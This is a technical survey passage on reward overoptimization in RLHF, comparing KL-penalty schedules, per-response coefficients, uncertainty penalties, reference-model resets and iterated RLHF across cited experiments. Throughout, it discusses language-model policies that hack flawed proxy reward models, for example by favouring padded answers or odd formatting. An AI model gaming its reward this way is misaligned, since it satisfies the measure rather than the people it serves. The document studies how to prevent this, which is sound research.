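*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ξ-PPO in a setting closer to ordinary RLHF. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of LLaMA. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward and labeled 30,000 comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They located the proxy point in several unpenalized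 PPO runs and used the most conservative value.

The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, as designed. But the gold reward kept changing, and response lengths varied more erratically than under any other method they tested. They conclude that a threshold on proxy reward may not be enough to indicate when overoptimization begins.

The three-response example shows how this can happen. A policy that always gives the accurate response B has an average proxy reward of 1.0 and a gold reward of 1. A policy that gives A and C half the time each has the same proxy reward but a gold reward of 0. The threshold allows both, and only the KL term selects a policy between them, which has a gold reward of 0.40. If a run has not yet minimized KL, or if its multiplier swings, the gold reward can change while the proxy reward stays the same.

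How the threshold is found may add a second error. In Gao and colleagues' sweep, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones at the same KL, but not a higher gold reward. If the threshold comes from unpenalized runs, a run that minimizes KL would therefore reach it at a lower KL, possibly before gold reward peaks.

The re-test is not a perfect replication. Dai, Chen and colleagues were promoting their own method, and they replaced the smooth function that bounds the multiplier with clipping because the smooth version reacted too slowly in their shorter runs. Still, they used learned reward models, which the re-tested method is intended for, and the original experiment did not.

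Learned multipliers can be unstable because simultaneous gradient steps can move away from the solution. In the simplest problem of this type, one variable x tries to increase the product xy while another variable y tries to decrease it, and the solution is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each update multiplies their distance from the solution by √1.01, so after 1,000 updates they are about 145 times as far away. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use this example to explain why standard guarantees for learned multipliers cover only the average over all updates, whereas developers deploy the last model. A KL term damps the motion, so real runs need not diverge. Li and colleagues propose updates that use a prediction of the next gradient, and prove that the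 last policy then converges to the optimum in the exact problem and to a neighborhood of it for policies represented by neural networks.

### Learned against fixed weights

Other evidence on adaptive weighting comes from safety training. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, then maximized helpfulness subject to a limit on average cost. A learned multiplier weights cost against reward but does not change the KL coefficient. They compared this multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the learned multiplier.

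As with proxy points, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would have the same optimum. So either the path training took mattered, or the best fixed weight lay between the values tested. The results do not show which explanation is correct.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) use a fixed penalty weight instead of a learned multiplier. The penalty applies only while average cost exceeds the limit, and they prove that a large enough weight keeps any violation below a chosen size. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons with existing methods. However, Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on absolute safety labels, so the preference may have little to do with the penalty.

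### Coefficients that differ between responses

The rules so far apply one coefficient to all responses at any given time. Suppose instead that each response y has its own coefficient β(y), so that the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β(y) · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). The optimum becomes

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( (r(x, y) − c)/β(y) − 1 ),

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This family includes policies that no single β can produce, so such a rule can move the reward-KL frontier in either direction. The table applies it to the three-response example, in which the proxy overrates C.

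| Coefficients for A, B and C | KL (nats) | Gold reward | Gold reward with a single β at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

A stricter coefficient on the overrated response works much better than the best single β, while a looser one leaves the policy worse than the reference. The difficulty is knowing which responses the proxy overrates.

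*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a KL coefficient multiplied by each image's reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The model can change freely on low-reward images, while the penalty holds it close to the original model on high-reward ones. This in effect assumes that further gains on high-reward images are more likely to come from flaws in the reward.

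In their ablation, this rule sped up training with little loss of image quality. But a factor between 0 and 1 lowers the average coefficient, and they found separately that a smaller constant coefficient speeds up training. When the reward was the accuracy of text in the image, the original model scored 0.59 and the trained one 0.92. The average coefficient would thus have risen during training from roughly 0.6 to 0.9 of its full value, so the rule acts partly as a schedule.

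With their full method, a separate preference score that was not used in training stayed at the original model's 0.87. Two competing methods reached a text accuracy of 0.97, but their preference scores fell to −0.64 and −0.81. Flow-GRPO, an older method with an ordinary KL penalty, did about as well as the full method, with a text accuracy of 0.92 and a preference score of 0.95. These figures support using a penalty but show no advantage from varying it by image.

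*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (2025) goes in the opposite direction, with a rule it also applies to language models. It sets the coefficient to β₀ − A, where β₀ is a baseline and A is the sample's advantage, meaning how much better it scored than expected. GRPO usually measures the advantage in standard deviations of reward within the group of responses. With β₀ = 0.1, a response one standard deviation below average would have a coefficient of 1.1, and one equally far above average would have −0.9. A negative coefficient rewards movement away from the reference. This makes sense if high scores are trustworthy, for example when a program checks the answers. With a flawed reward model, the rule weakens the restraint on the responses most likely to exploit the flaw, as in the second row of the table.

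*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) strengthens the penalty when the advantage is large, whether positive or negative. For example, with a quadratic penalty on the probability ratio and a constant coefficient, the best change in the ratio is proportional to the advantage, so an extreme advantage produces an extreme update. Making the coefficient proportional to the size of the advantage prevents this, because the best change then has the same size for every token. The weighted penalty outperformed a plain KL term in all six experiments. Both penalties restrain the policy relative to the one that generated the samples but, like PPO's clipping, do not limit its total distance from the reference.

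### Penalties for an uncertain reward model

High reward scores are an indirect sign of reward model error. Other methods estimate where the reward model is unreliable and lower the reward there. Like the conservative ensembles of Coste and colleagues, these methods can increase the true reward achieved at a given KL divergence.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives those ensemble rules from one formula. If a response has a distribution of plausible rewards r, its pessimistic reward is

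−β · log E[exp(−r/β)].

This formula gives the mean for a very large β and the lowest plausible reward for a very small β. A second-order approximation gives the variance-adjusted mean. Suppose four reward models score a response at 4 and a fifth scores it at −1. The mean is 3, and the formula gives 2.78 at β = 10, 0.58 at β = 1 and −0.84 at β = 0.1. When the same β also multiplies the KL penalty, lowering it lets the policy move further from the reference but reduces the reward for disputed responses.

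A single reward model can also supply an estimate of uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains a reward model that outputs a distribution for each response. During reinforcement learning, it computes an uncertainty by comparing that distribution with those of recent responses, then subtracts a fixed multiple of this uncertainty from the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes a response more the farther it lies from the supervised model's responses in the reward model's internal representation, relative to how much those responses vary in that direction. A worst-case derivation supports this penalty, since the data constrain the reward model least in directions where the supervised responses hardly vary.

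Dai, Chen and colleagues' method provides the strongest comparison with a KL penalty. They train the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in its preference data. If the policy picks a token to which the reward model gives a probability below 1 in 10,000, they assign a very low value to continuing from there. Responses without such tokens keep their ordinary values.

This signal tracks the reward model's errors. In one run, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons between responses made only of supported tokens, but on 58% when the responses contained unsupported ones. The corresponding figures in two other runs were 72% and 62%, and 75% and 59%. The method also had the highest gold reward with all three proxies. Dai, Chen and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL and found that the method's gold reward kept rising at distances where it had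 already begun to fall in runs with various KL coefficients, which is evidence of a higher frontier.

Another test used a reward model trained on the original preference labels and GPT-4o as the judge. Elo ratings, which summarize pairwise wins, started at 1,178 for the initial model. Plain PPO reached 1,182 after 79 steps and fell to 1,164 after 158, while the new method rose to 1,225 and then 1,254. The remaining weakness is that the reward model can still score familiar tokens inaccurately. If it learned to overrate padding from its training data, it would still overrate padding under the new method.

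### Schedules

The simplest signal is time. A schedule fixes β in advance for each step, usually starting high and ending low, so the policy can diverge little early and much more later.

Lowering β over time suits runs in which early updates are the most fragile, or in which the reward remains accurate far from the reference. It suits a fixed, learned reward model less well, because the schedule relaxes the penalty as the policy moves away from the reference and the reward model becomes less reliable. On the example curve, lowering β to 0.05 would move the policy past the peak and leave it worse than the reference. If the policy has time to adjust to each change in β, only the final β determines where it ends up, so a schedule that ends at zero depends on training stopping in time.

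Controlled comparisons are few, and most involve rewards with little room for overoptimization. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains models to turn questions into database queries. Using a version of Gemma 4, it compares training without a KL penalty to a schedule that sets β to 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and then zero. The schedule improved accuracy by 2.09%. Without a penalty, entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell half as fast and learning continued past step 100. The experiment shows that a small early penalty can have a lasting benefit, but it had no run with a constant β, so the decay may not have contributed.

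*KDRL* (2025) compares constant coefficients with a linear decay to a minimum value, and the decay gave the best overall performance in training models to reason. Its KL term, however, measures divergence from a stronger teacher model. A large coefficient early on makes the student imitate the teacher, and a smaller one later lets it improve beyond the teacher. The penalty is relaxed because the teacher eventually stops being useful, a reason that has no direct counterpart when the reference is the policy's own starting point.

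The comparison closest to ordinary RLHF is in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which divides β by i in the i-th iteration of training and keeps the original reference model. In the earlier example with normally distributed proxy scores, this schedule would permit 25 times as much KL in the fifth iteration as in the first. It clearly outperformed a fixed β but did worse than replacing the reference model during training. If the fixed β was too strict, part of the improvement may come simply from ending with a smaller β.

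## Resetting the reference model during reinforcement learning

A reference reset leaves β alone and replaces the model from which the penalty measures divergence. Training then runs in rounds:

1. Train the policy against a fixed reference for some number of steps.
2. Copy the current policy into the reference.
3. Continue training the same policy against the new reference, and repeat.

Each time the current policy is copied into the reference model, the KL penalty restarts from zero. It then keeps the policy close to where the last round ended instead of close to the supervised model.

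### What repeated rounds converge to

Suppose that every round reaches its optimum. By the exact solution, the first round ends at π₁, which is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). The second round uses π₁ as its reference, so it ends at

π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(2r(x, y)/β).

Every further round multiplies by exp(r/β) again, and after i rounds

πᵢ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(i · r(x, y)/β) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/(β/i)).

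The normalizing constants do not depend on y, so the final rescaling absorbs them. The result is exactly the optimum of a single round against the original reference with a coefficient of β/i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, gives this derivation and concludes that a smaller constant β can reach any optimum that resets can. If resets produce a better model, the improvement must come from the path that training takes.

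The table follows the earlier example with three responses through four rounds at β = 1.

| Round | Equivalent constant β | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from π₀ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.38 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.91 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 2.54 |

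The KL that enters the penalty never exceeds 0.28 nats, and it is smallest in the round with the worst gold reward. A developer who resets the reference therefore has to track the divergence from π₀ separately. The number of rounds also replaces β as the limit on how far the policy moves from π₀. As i grows, β/i approaches zero, and the policy ends up always giving the padded answer, however large β is.

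The effect of the KL penalty also depends on the number of updates between resets. The penalty's gradient is zero where the policy equals the reference, so the penalty would have no effect if the trainer reset the reference after every update. If resets are very far apart, the reference is effectively fixed.

In practice, rounds stop before reaching their optimum, which makes resets differ from a smaller β in a way the proof does not cover. The optimum under a fixed reference does not depend on the path training takes, but a reset carries any under- or over-optimization from one round into the next reference. The penalty then discourages the policy from moving away from it, which could preserve a good intermediate policy or an exploit.

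### When to reset

Resets are common in the training of reasoning models, where a program can often check the answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains why one method, prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), uses them. After a few hundred steps, the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference dominates the reward in the objective, so learning stalls.

In a long training run at NVIDIA, reported in *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, with β set to 0.0001. They reset the reference model when validation scores fell or leveled off, or when KL jumped. Each time, they also cleared the optimizer's state, the running averages that scale its updates.

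The validation score on programming-contest problems dropped sharply when the first stage of training was extended without a reset. After a reset, validation scores continued to improve under the same settings. This is the cleanest comparison in the run, because later resets coincided with other changes, such as more sampled responses per prompt. Even here, the reset also cleared the optimizer's state, which may explain part of the improvement. The final model gained an average of 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on coding over its starting point, but those gains come from the whole training recipe.

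It is also unclear whether the penalty dominated. At β = 0.0001, a divergence of 1,000 nats carries a penalty of only 0.1 reward points. However, Liu, Diao and colleagues put the k3 estimator in the loss, and both its value and its gradient become very large when the policy samples something that the reference model considers far more likely than the policy does. A few such samples could dominate an update even when the average divergence is modest, and they may explain some of the jumps in KL.

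In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used a fixed interval instead, replacing the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. It trained the reasoning model R1-Zero this way for 10,400 steps with a β of 0.001. If each of the 26 rounds had converged, the final policy would match one trained against the original reference with a constant β of about 0.00004. The rewards came from rules that checked the answer and its format. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs.

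The later model R1 did need a learned reward for general helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek-AI used this preference reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that more steps with it may lead to reward hacking. It thus guarded against reward hacking by limiting training on this reward rather than by relying on the KL penalty.

A moving average replaces the reference gradually, moving its parameters a small fraction of the way toward the policy's after each update. With a fraction of 1/200, the reference trails a steadily moving policy by about 200 updates. The penalty then limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it gets from its starting point. If the policy stopped changing, the reference would catch up and the penalty would vanish, so the policy can settle only where the gradient of the reward alone is zero.

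Elastic Reset, from 2023, also changes the policy. According to Ackermann and colleagues, it keeps a moving average of the policy's parameters. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the policy with that average, then resets the average to the initial model. Because the average starts at the initial model and lags behind the policy, each reset moves the policy back toward the initial model, whereas copying the policy into the reference lets the policy move further away.

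| Method | When it resets | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Up RL* | When validation scores stall or fall, or KL jumps | Reference, with the current policy; optimizer state cleared |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Every 400 steps | Reference, with the current policy |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Every 200 steps | Reference, with the current policy |
| Moving average | A little at every step | Reference, moved toward the policy |
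| Elastic Reset | After a fixed number of steps | Policy, with its moving average; average, with the initial model |

Resetting the reference model when the reward plateaus can be riskier with a learned reward model than with a program that checks answers. When the proxy reward levels off under a penalty, the policy may have reached the point where the added KL penalty would outweigh any further gain in reward. A reset then lowers the equivalent coefficient from β/i to β/(i + 1). If a program checks the answers, the remaining reward gains mostly reflect real improvement. With a learned reward model, the plateau may be keeping the policy from passing the peak in gold reward. Liu, Diao and colleagues could decide when to reset by watching validation scores on tasks with checkable answers, which are close to a gold reward, but someone with only the proxy score cannot do this.

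Another reason to reset the reference model is to speed up learning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that resets allow a strong penalty in every round, which makes each round easier to solve, without limiting where the policy ends up.

### A test with a gold reward model

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resetting the reference model reduces overoptimization. They used the TL;DR Reddit summarization task, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They labeled 278,496 pairs of summaries with this model and trained proxy reward models on the labels, starting each from the supervised policy. They then trained policies from two model families with a variant of GRPO, either keeping the reference fixed or resetting it every 200 steps. The win rates below are the share of comparisons in which the gold model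 scored the policy's summary above the dataset's reference summary.

| Policy | Supervised model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets | Change from resets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% | +15.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% | +7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% | +16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% | −0.5 |

With resets, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the 2.8-billion-parameter one without them. Three of the four differences in win rate between resetting the reference and keeping it fixed are large, though the published results don't include the spread across seeds. The exception is the larger Qwen model, which already had the highest win rate with a fixed reference and may have had less room to improve. In the same experiments, resetting the reference inside DPO, a method called TR-DPO, changed win rates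 by less than two points.

Resets would look good against a fixed reference with a badly chosen β, so a fair comparison needs a range of coefficients. For the smaller Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues tried six values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and five values from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. Five converged rounds at 0.3 correspond to 0.06 with a fixed reference, so the two ranges overlap in effective strength. On a plot of gold reward against KL from the initial model, no β with a fixed reference matched the resets. This is direct evidence that resets raise the reward-KL frontier. In their own sweep, Gao and colleagues found no constant coefficient that raised it.

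They also compared two runs over the course of training, one with a constant β of 0.06 and one with resets and a β of 0.3. At step 1,200, the end of the sixth round, the equivalent coefficient for the run with resets is 0.05, so the two runs should have similar proxy rewards. Their proxy rewards were similar, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward, so the equivalence roughly held only for proxy reward.

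The β/i schedule from the previous section is an even closer comparison, because it keeps the original reference but has the same optimum in each round as resetting does, provided earlier rounds have converged. Its partial success suggests that some of the benefit of resets comes from starting with a strict penalty and relaxing it. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the rest to the new reference, which keeps the policy near the good region found in the previous round. Under the schedule, the policy only has to stay within a certain distance of its starting point, so it can move in another direction.

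There may be a more technical reason why the two differ. The proof of equivalence uses the ordinary penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀). In these experiments the trainer put the standard estimate from the TRL library in the loss, which for GRPO is k3 and so in effect penalizes the reversed divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π). The optimum for the reversed penalty is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · β/(λ − r(x, y)),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Repeating this step does not give the same policy as lowering β. In the three-response example, two rounds at β = 1 lead to a proxy reward of 1.61 and a gold reward of 0.140, while one round at β = 0.5 leads to 1.54 and 0.121. The policy with resets is slightly better on both. That difference is far too small to explain a gain of 16 points, and the example is not a language model, but repeating the experiment with k1 in the reward would remove the doubt.

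### Gradient norm and flat optima

Ackermann and colleagues explain the improvement by how sharply the reward changes around the policy. An optimum is flat if small changes to the policy's parameters barely lower the reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot. In their account, exploits tend to be sharp. For instance, a judge model might give a wrong answer a high score because of one odd piece of formatting, and the score would drop sharply if the formatting changed slightly.

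Three quantities were measured during training of the smaller Pythia model. The gradient norm is the size of the reward's slope with respect to the parameters. Sharpness is the largest drop in reward across 32 random perturbations of the parameters. The proxy's accuracy was measured by its Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of responses sampled from the current policy and labeled by the gold model. At the start of each round, the gradient norm spiked and the reward rose quickly. After the reward leveled off, the gradient norm, sharpness, and the proxy's loss all fell, so the next round began in a region where the proxy was more accurate.

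They therefore recommend training past the plateau before resetting, whereas ProRL resets once progress stalls. In runs of 1,500 steps, longer rounds gave a better tradeoff between gold reward and KL. They chose 200 steps per round because 400 required too much compute.

The theoretical argument has three steps:

- Stochastic gradient descent favors flat optima, as if the objective contained a small penalty on the squared gradient norm. The effect appears mostly late in training.
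- At a flat optimum, two similar responses from the policy rarely have very different proxy rewards.
- If similar responses have similar true quality, any pair of similar responses with a large gap in proxy reward reveals an error in the proxy.

The last step comes with a bound. Call two responses similar if their distance is at most δ, and suppose that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let P be the probability that two responses drawn from the policy are similar and yet differ by more than K in proxy reward, where K is greater than Lδ. The proxy's Bradley-Terry loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

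2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P.

For example, with Lδ = 0.5, K = 3 and P = 0.1, the excess is at least 2 · (0.953 − 0.622)² · 0.1, or about 0.02.

The proof makes strong assumptions for language models. It treats a response as a point in a continuous space and the policy as a normal distribution of fixed shape around a mean, and it needs a proxy reward that varies smoothly. But language models choose discrete tokens, and there is no agreed measure of distance between two responses. True quality can also change abruptly, since altering one digit can make a correct solution wrong. The researchers acknowledge these limits and rely on experiments where the assumptions don't hold.

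Even where the assumptions hold, the bound shows only that sharpness implies errors, so a flat optimum can still be inaccurate. For example, if a reward model consistently overrates longer answers, its error changes gradually across a wide range of answers, and a policy could settle on very long ones at a flat optimum. Ackermann and colleagues warn that favoring flat regions might encourage reward hacking with such a reward model, though they did not see this happen.

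Flatness also does not easily explain why resets beat the β/i schedule. A policy on that schedule can settle just as well after each reduction in β, so its gradient norm should fall too. Only with resets does the penalty then hold the policy near where it settled. The main evidence for flatness is that gradient norm, sharpness and proxy error fall together within each round, but convergence alone could lower the gradient norm. Stronger evidence comes from a separate test in which penalizing the gradient norm directly, without any KL term, improved results.

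### Resets on AlpacaFarm

The advantage largely disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following general instructions. Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano both to label the preference data and to judge the final answers. They searched for the best coefficient for each method and model size, and used the win rate on training prompts to decide when to stop each run early. The table shows win rates against reference answers.

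| Training | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |

Resets and a tuned penalty scored within half a point of each other for the two smaller models, but resets scored 3.6 points lower for the largest. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers repeated the whole pipeline from supervised training onward with three seeds. The fixed reference gave win rates of 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, and resets gave 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%. The averages are 30.4% and 30.6%, so the choice of method mattered much less than the seed. Resets did better only with the third seed, which gave the highest win rates under both methods.

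Several differences between the two experiments could explain the change. The runs for the smallest and largest models lasted at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at an interval of 200, and early stopping may have ended some runs sooner. If resets help by letting the policy settle several times, these runs were too short for that benefit to appear. Early stopping also protects a policy with a fixed reference from the decline that resets might have prevented. The errors of a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences may also be less often of the sharp kind. The AlpacaFarm comparison, with a tuned coefficient and a chosen stopping point, is closer to what a developer would do in practice, and resets brought no reliable gain there.

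### Retraining the reward model as well

Resetting the reference model is easy to confuse with iterated RLHF because both divide training into rounds. A reset keeps the same reward model, including its errors, and adds no information about what people want. Iterated RLHF adds this information in each round, when developers collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and use them to train a new reward model.

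Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate what retraining could gain. They assumed that the constants a and b stay the same in every round, and that distances d = √KL add up across rounds. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gold reward is

k · (d/k) · (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Using k rounds instead of one over the same total distance d adds b · d · log k to the gold reward. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single round peaks at d = 4.48 with a gold reward of 1.79. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add 0.4 · 4.48 · log 4, or 2.49, for a total of 4.28. With k rounds, the peak would also be k times as far out and k times as high.

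These numbers cannot hold for large k, because the gain at a fixed distance would grow without limit as the rounds became shorter. The formula predicts this because the curve's slope is infinite at zero, where the formula is known to be wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore say the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, which they did not determine. The assumption that distances add is more plausible. In the four-round example at the start of this section, adding the square roots of the four KL values and squaring the sum gives 2.85 nats, compared with a true divergence of 2.54.

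In the formula, the whole gain comes from the term with b, which mainly reflects the proxy's failures outside its training data. Collecting new comparisons moves the training data along with the policy, so those failures start over in each round. Resetting the reference without changing the reward model leaves the training data where they were, so there is no reason to expect the extra b · d · log k.

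Combining retraining with resets has a less obvious effect. If round j uses the reward model rⱼ and every round converges, the policy after k rounds is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp((r₁(x, y) + … + r_k(x, y))/β).

If each of k rounds trains the policy to its optimum against a new reward model, and the reference is then reset to that policy, the final policy is the optimum for the average of all k reward models with a KL coefficient of β/k. Suppose the first reward model overrates padded answers by 2 points and the later ones don't. The first round multiplies the odds of a padded answer by an extra exp(2/β). Later rounds don't increase this factor, but only a reward model that underrated padded answers would reduce it. Restarting from the supervised model in each round discards the factor, along with everything else the policy has learned.

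### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested these choices on AlpacaFarm. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against 70-million-parameter proxy reward models, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold reward. In each of four rounds, they collected labels for responses to 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a β of 0.0001. Most configurations had eight seeds.

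When each round started the policy from the supervised model and trained the reward model on all the comparisons so far, the gold reward at a given KL rose from round to round, improving the frontier. In the first round, gold reward became negative beyond about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive at those distances. The gains shrank after the third round, and slight overoptimization remained after the fourth.

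Pooling all the comparisons worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of constant size, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Averaging the outputs or parameters of successive reward models did not clearly improve on using the latest model alone. With larger proxies of 160 million parameters, using the successive models' average or lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data.

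Wolf and colleagues also compared three starting policies for each round:

- the original supervised model;
- the final policy of the previous round;
- a model whose parameters lie between the previous round's starting and final parameters.

Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice, and continuing from the last policy was the worst. The continued policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. The reward model did not cause this, because runs that sampled comparisons the same way improved every round when they restarted from the supervised model. The researchers point to falling entropy, which leaves the policy with few alternatives to learn from. Interpolation improved steadily and benefited from the larger proxies, but it did not catch up with the supervised restart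 within four rounds and could not recover seeds that had overoptimized badly.

For the interpolated starts, the penalty measured divergence from the new starting point. Continuing from the last policy is the extreme case of interpolation, so it amounts to resetting the reference model and using a new reward model. Its failure suggests that a reset should come before gold reward falls, since even a better reward model may not repair the policy afterward.

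The formula for k rounds assumes that each round covers a small part of the total distance. With such a small β and 6,000 steps, each of these rounds could run well past its own peak, so the failure doesn't refute the formula. The best configuration doesn't test the formula either, because every round started over from the supervised model instead of adding to the distance already covered.

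## Why a fixed reference can stall learning

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues prove that training against a fixed reference can stall for an exponentially long time before finding the best response, even if the base model (the starting point for training) already gives that response fairly often. They also prove that several algorithms resembling PPO and GRPO avoid this when they reset the reference. The theory assumes the reward is correct, so applying it to overoptimization needs a separate argument.

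### Response coverage

For each prompt, take the probability that a model gives a response with the highest possible reward. Response coverage is the average over prompts of one divided by this probability:

C(π) = E[1/π(Y*|x)],

where Y* is the set of highest-reward responses to prompt x. This is the average number of samples needed to see an optimal response, so a smaller number means better coverage. A model that answers every prompt optimally one time in six has a coverage of 6. If it succeeds half the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, its coverage is (2 + 100)/2, or 51, nearly all of it due to the hard prompts.

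Best-of-N sampling fails only if none of the N responses is optimal, which happens with probability at most C/N. The actual probability is often much lower. If each response has a one-in-six chance of being optimal on every prompt, sampling 26 responses fails less than 1% of the time. In the mixed case, sampling 100 responses fails about 18% of the time.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that good coverage, in a closely related sense, is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. In its experiment on a graph reasoning task, coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did and could get worse during training while KL kept improving.

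Best-of-N always samples from the base model, so its coverage stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the responses come from the policy, whose coverage changes during training. If the policy stops producing the best response, it can no longer learn that response.

### Coverage collapse

REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that PPO and GRPO build on, follows the gradient of the average reward minus any KL penalty. Huang and colleagues study it on a single prompt, where each response has its own adjustable score and a probability proportional to exp(score). They use exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise.

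Let ε be the acceptable shortfall from the maximum reward. For ε = 0.01, their example has 102 responses:

| Response | Reward | Probability under the base model | First change in score, per unit of learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 | +0.085 |
| Second-best | 0.97 | 1/3 | +0.160 |
| 100 worthless ones | 0 | 1/2 in total | −0.002 each |

REINFORCE changes a response's score by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which starts at 0.49. The second-best response has a slightly lower reward than the best one but is twice as likely, so its score rises almost twice as fast and it becomes even more likely. The average reward keeps rising because the worthless responses become less likely, but the best response also becomes very unlikely.

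Training stalls once the average reward is near 0.97, because the score of a best response with a probability of one in a million then changes by only 3 × 10⁻⁸ per unit of learning rate. The policy still needs to reach that response, since the second-best one falls short by 3ε.

For a policy that eventually stays within ε of the maximum, Huang and colleagues prove that coverage must first exceed

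(1/7) · exp(1/(4√ε)).

At ε = 0.01 the bound is only 1.7, which is below the starting value of 6 and therefore uninformative. At ε = 0.0001 it is above 10 billion, and training takes at least 57 billion steps at the highest learning rate the theorem allows. Best-of-N would still need only 26 samples from the base model for a 99% chance of drawing the best response.

The result holds for every KL coefficient β. A strong penalty keeps the policy too close to the base model to reach the target. With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the optimum has an average reward of only 0.71. To stay within ε of the maximum, β can be at most 3ε/log 4, or about 2.2ε, which is 0.00022 at ε = 0.0001. If the best response has become a million times rarer than under the base model, a penalty this weak adds only about 0.003 to its effective reward. REINFORCE then multiplies that by the response's tiny probability, so the penalty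 noticeably pulls the policy back toward the base model only after coverage has collapsed.

The direction of the KL divergence also doesn't help a policy that is stuck always giving the second-best response. That policy has a smaller penalty because it is log 3 (1.10 nats) from the base model, while a policy that always gives the best response is log 6 (1.79 nats) away.

The stall was shorter in a milder version of the example, where Huang and colleagues lowered the second reward to 0.8 and the best response's starting probability to 1/16. With β at 0.042, nearly the largest value that allows an average reward of 0.99, REINFORCE took 7,364 steps to reach that reward.

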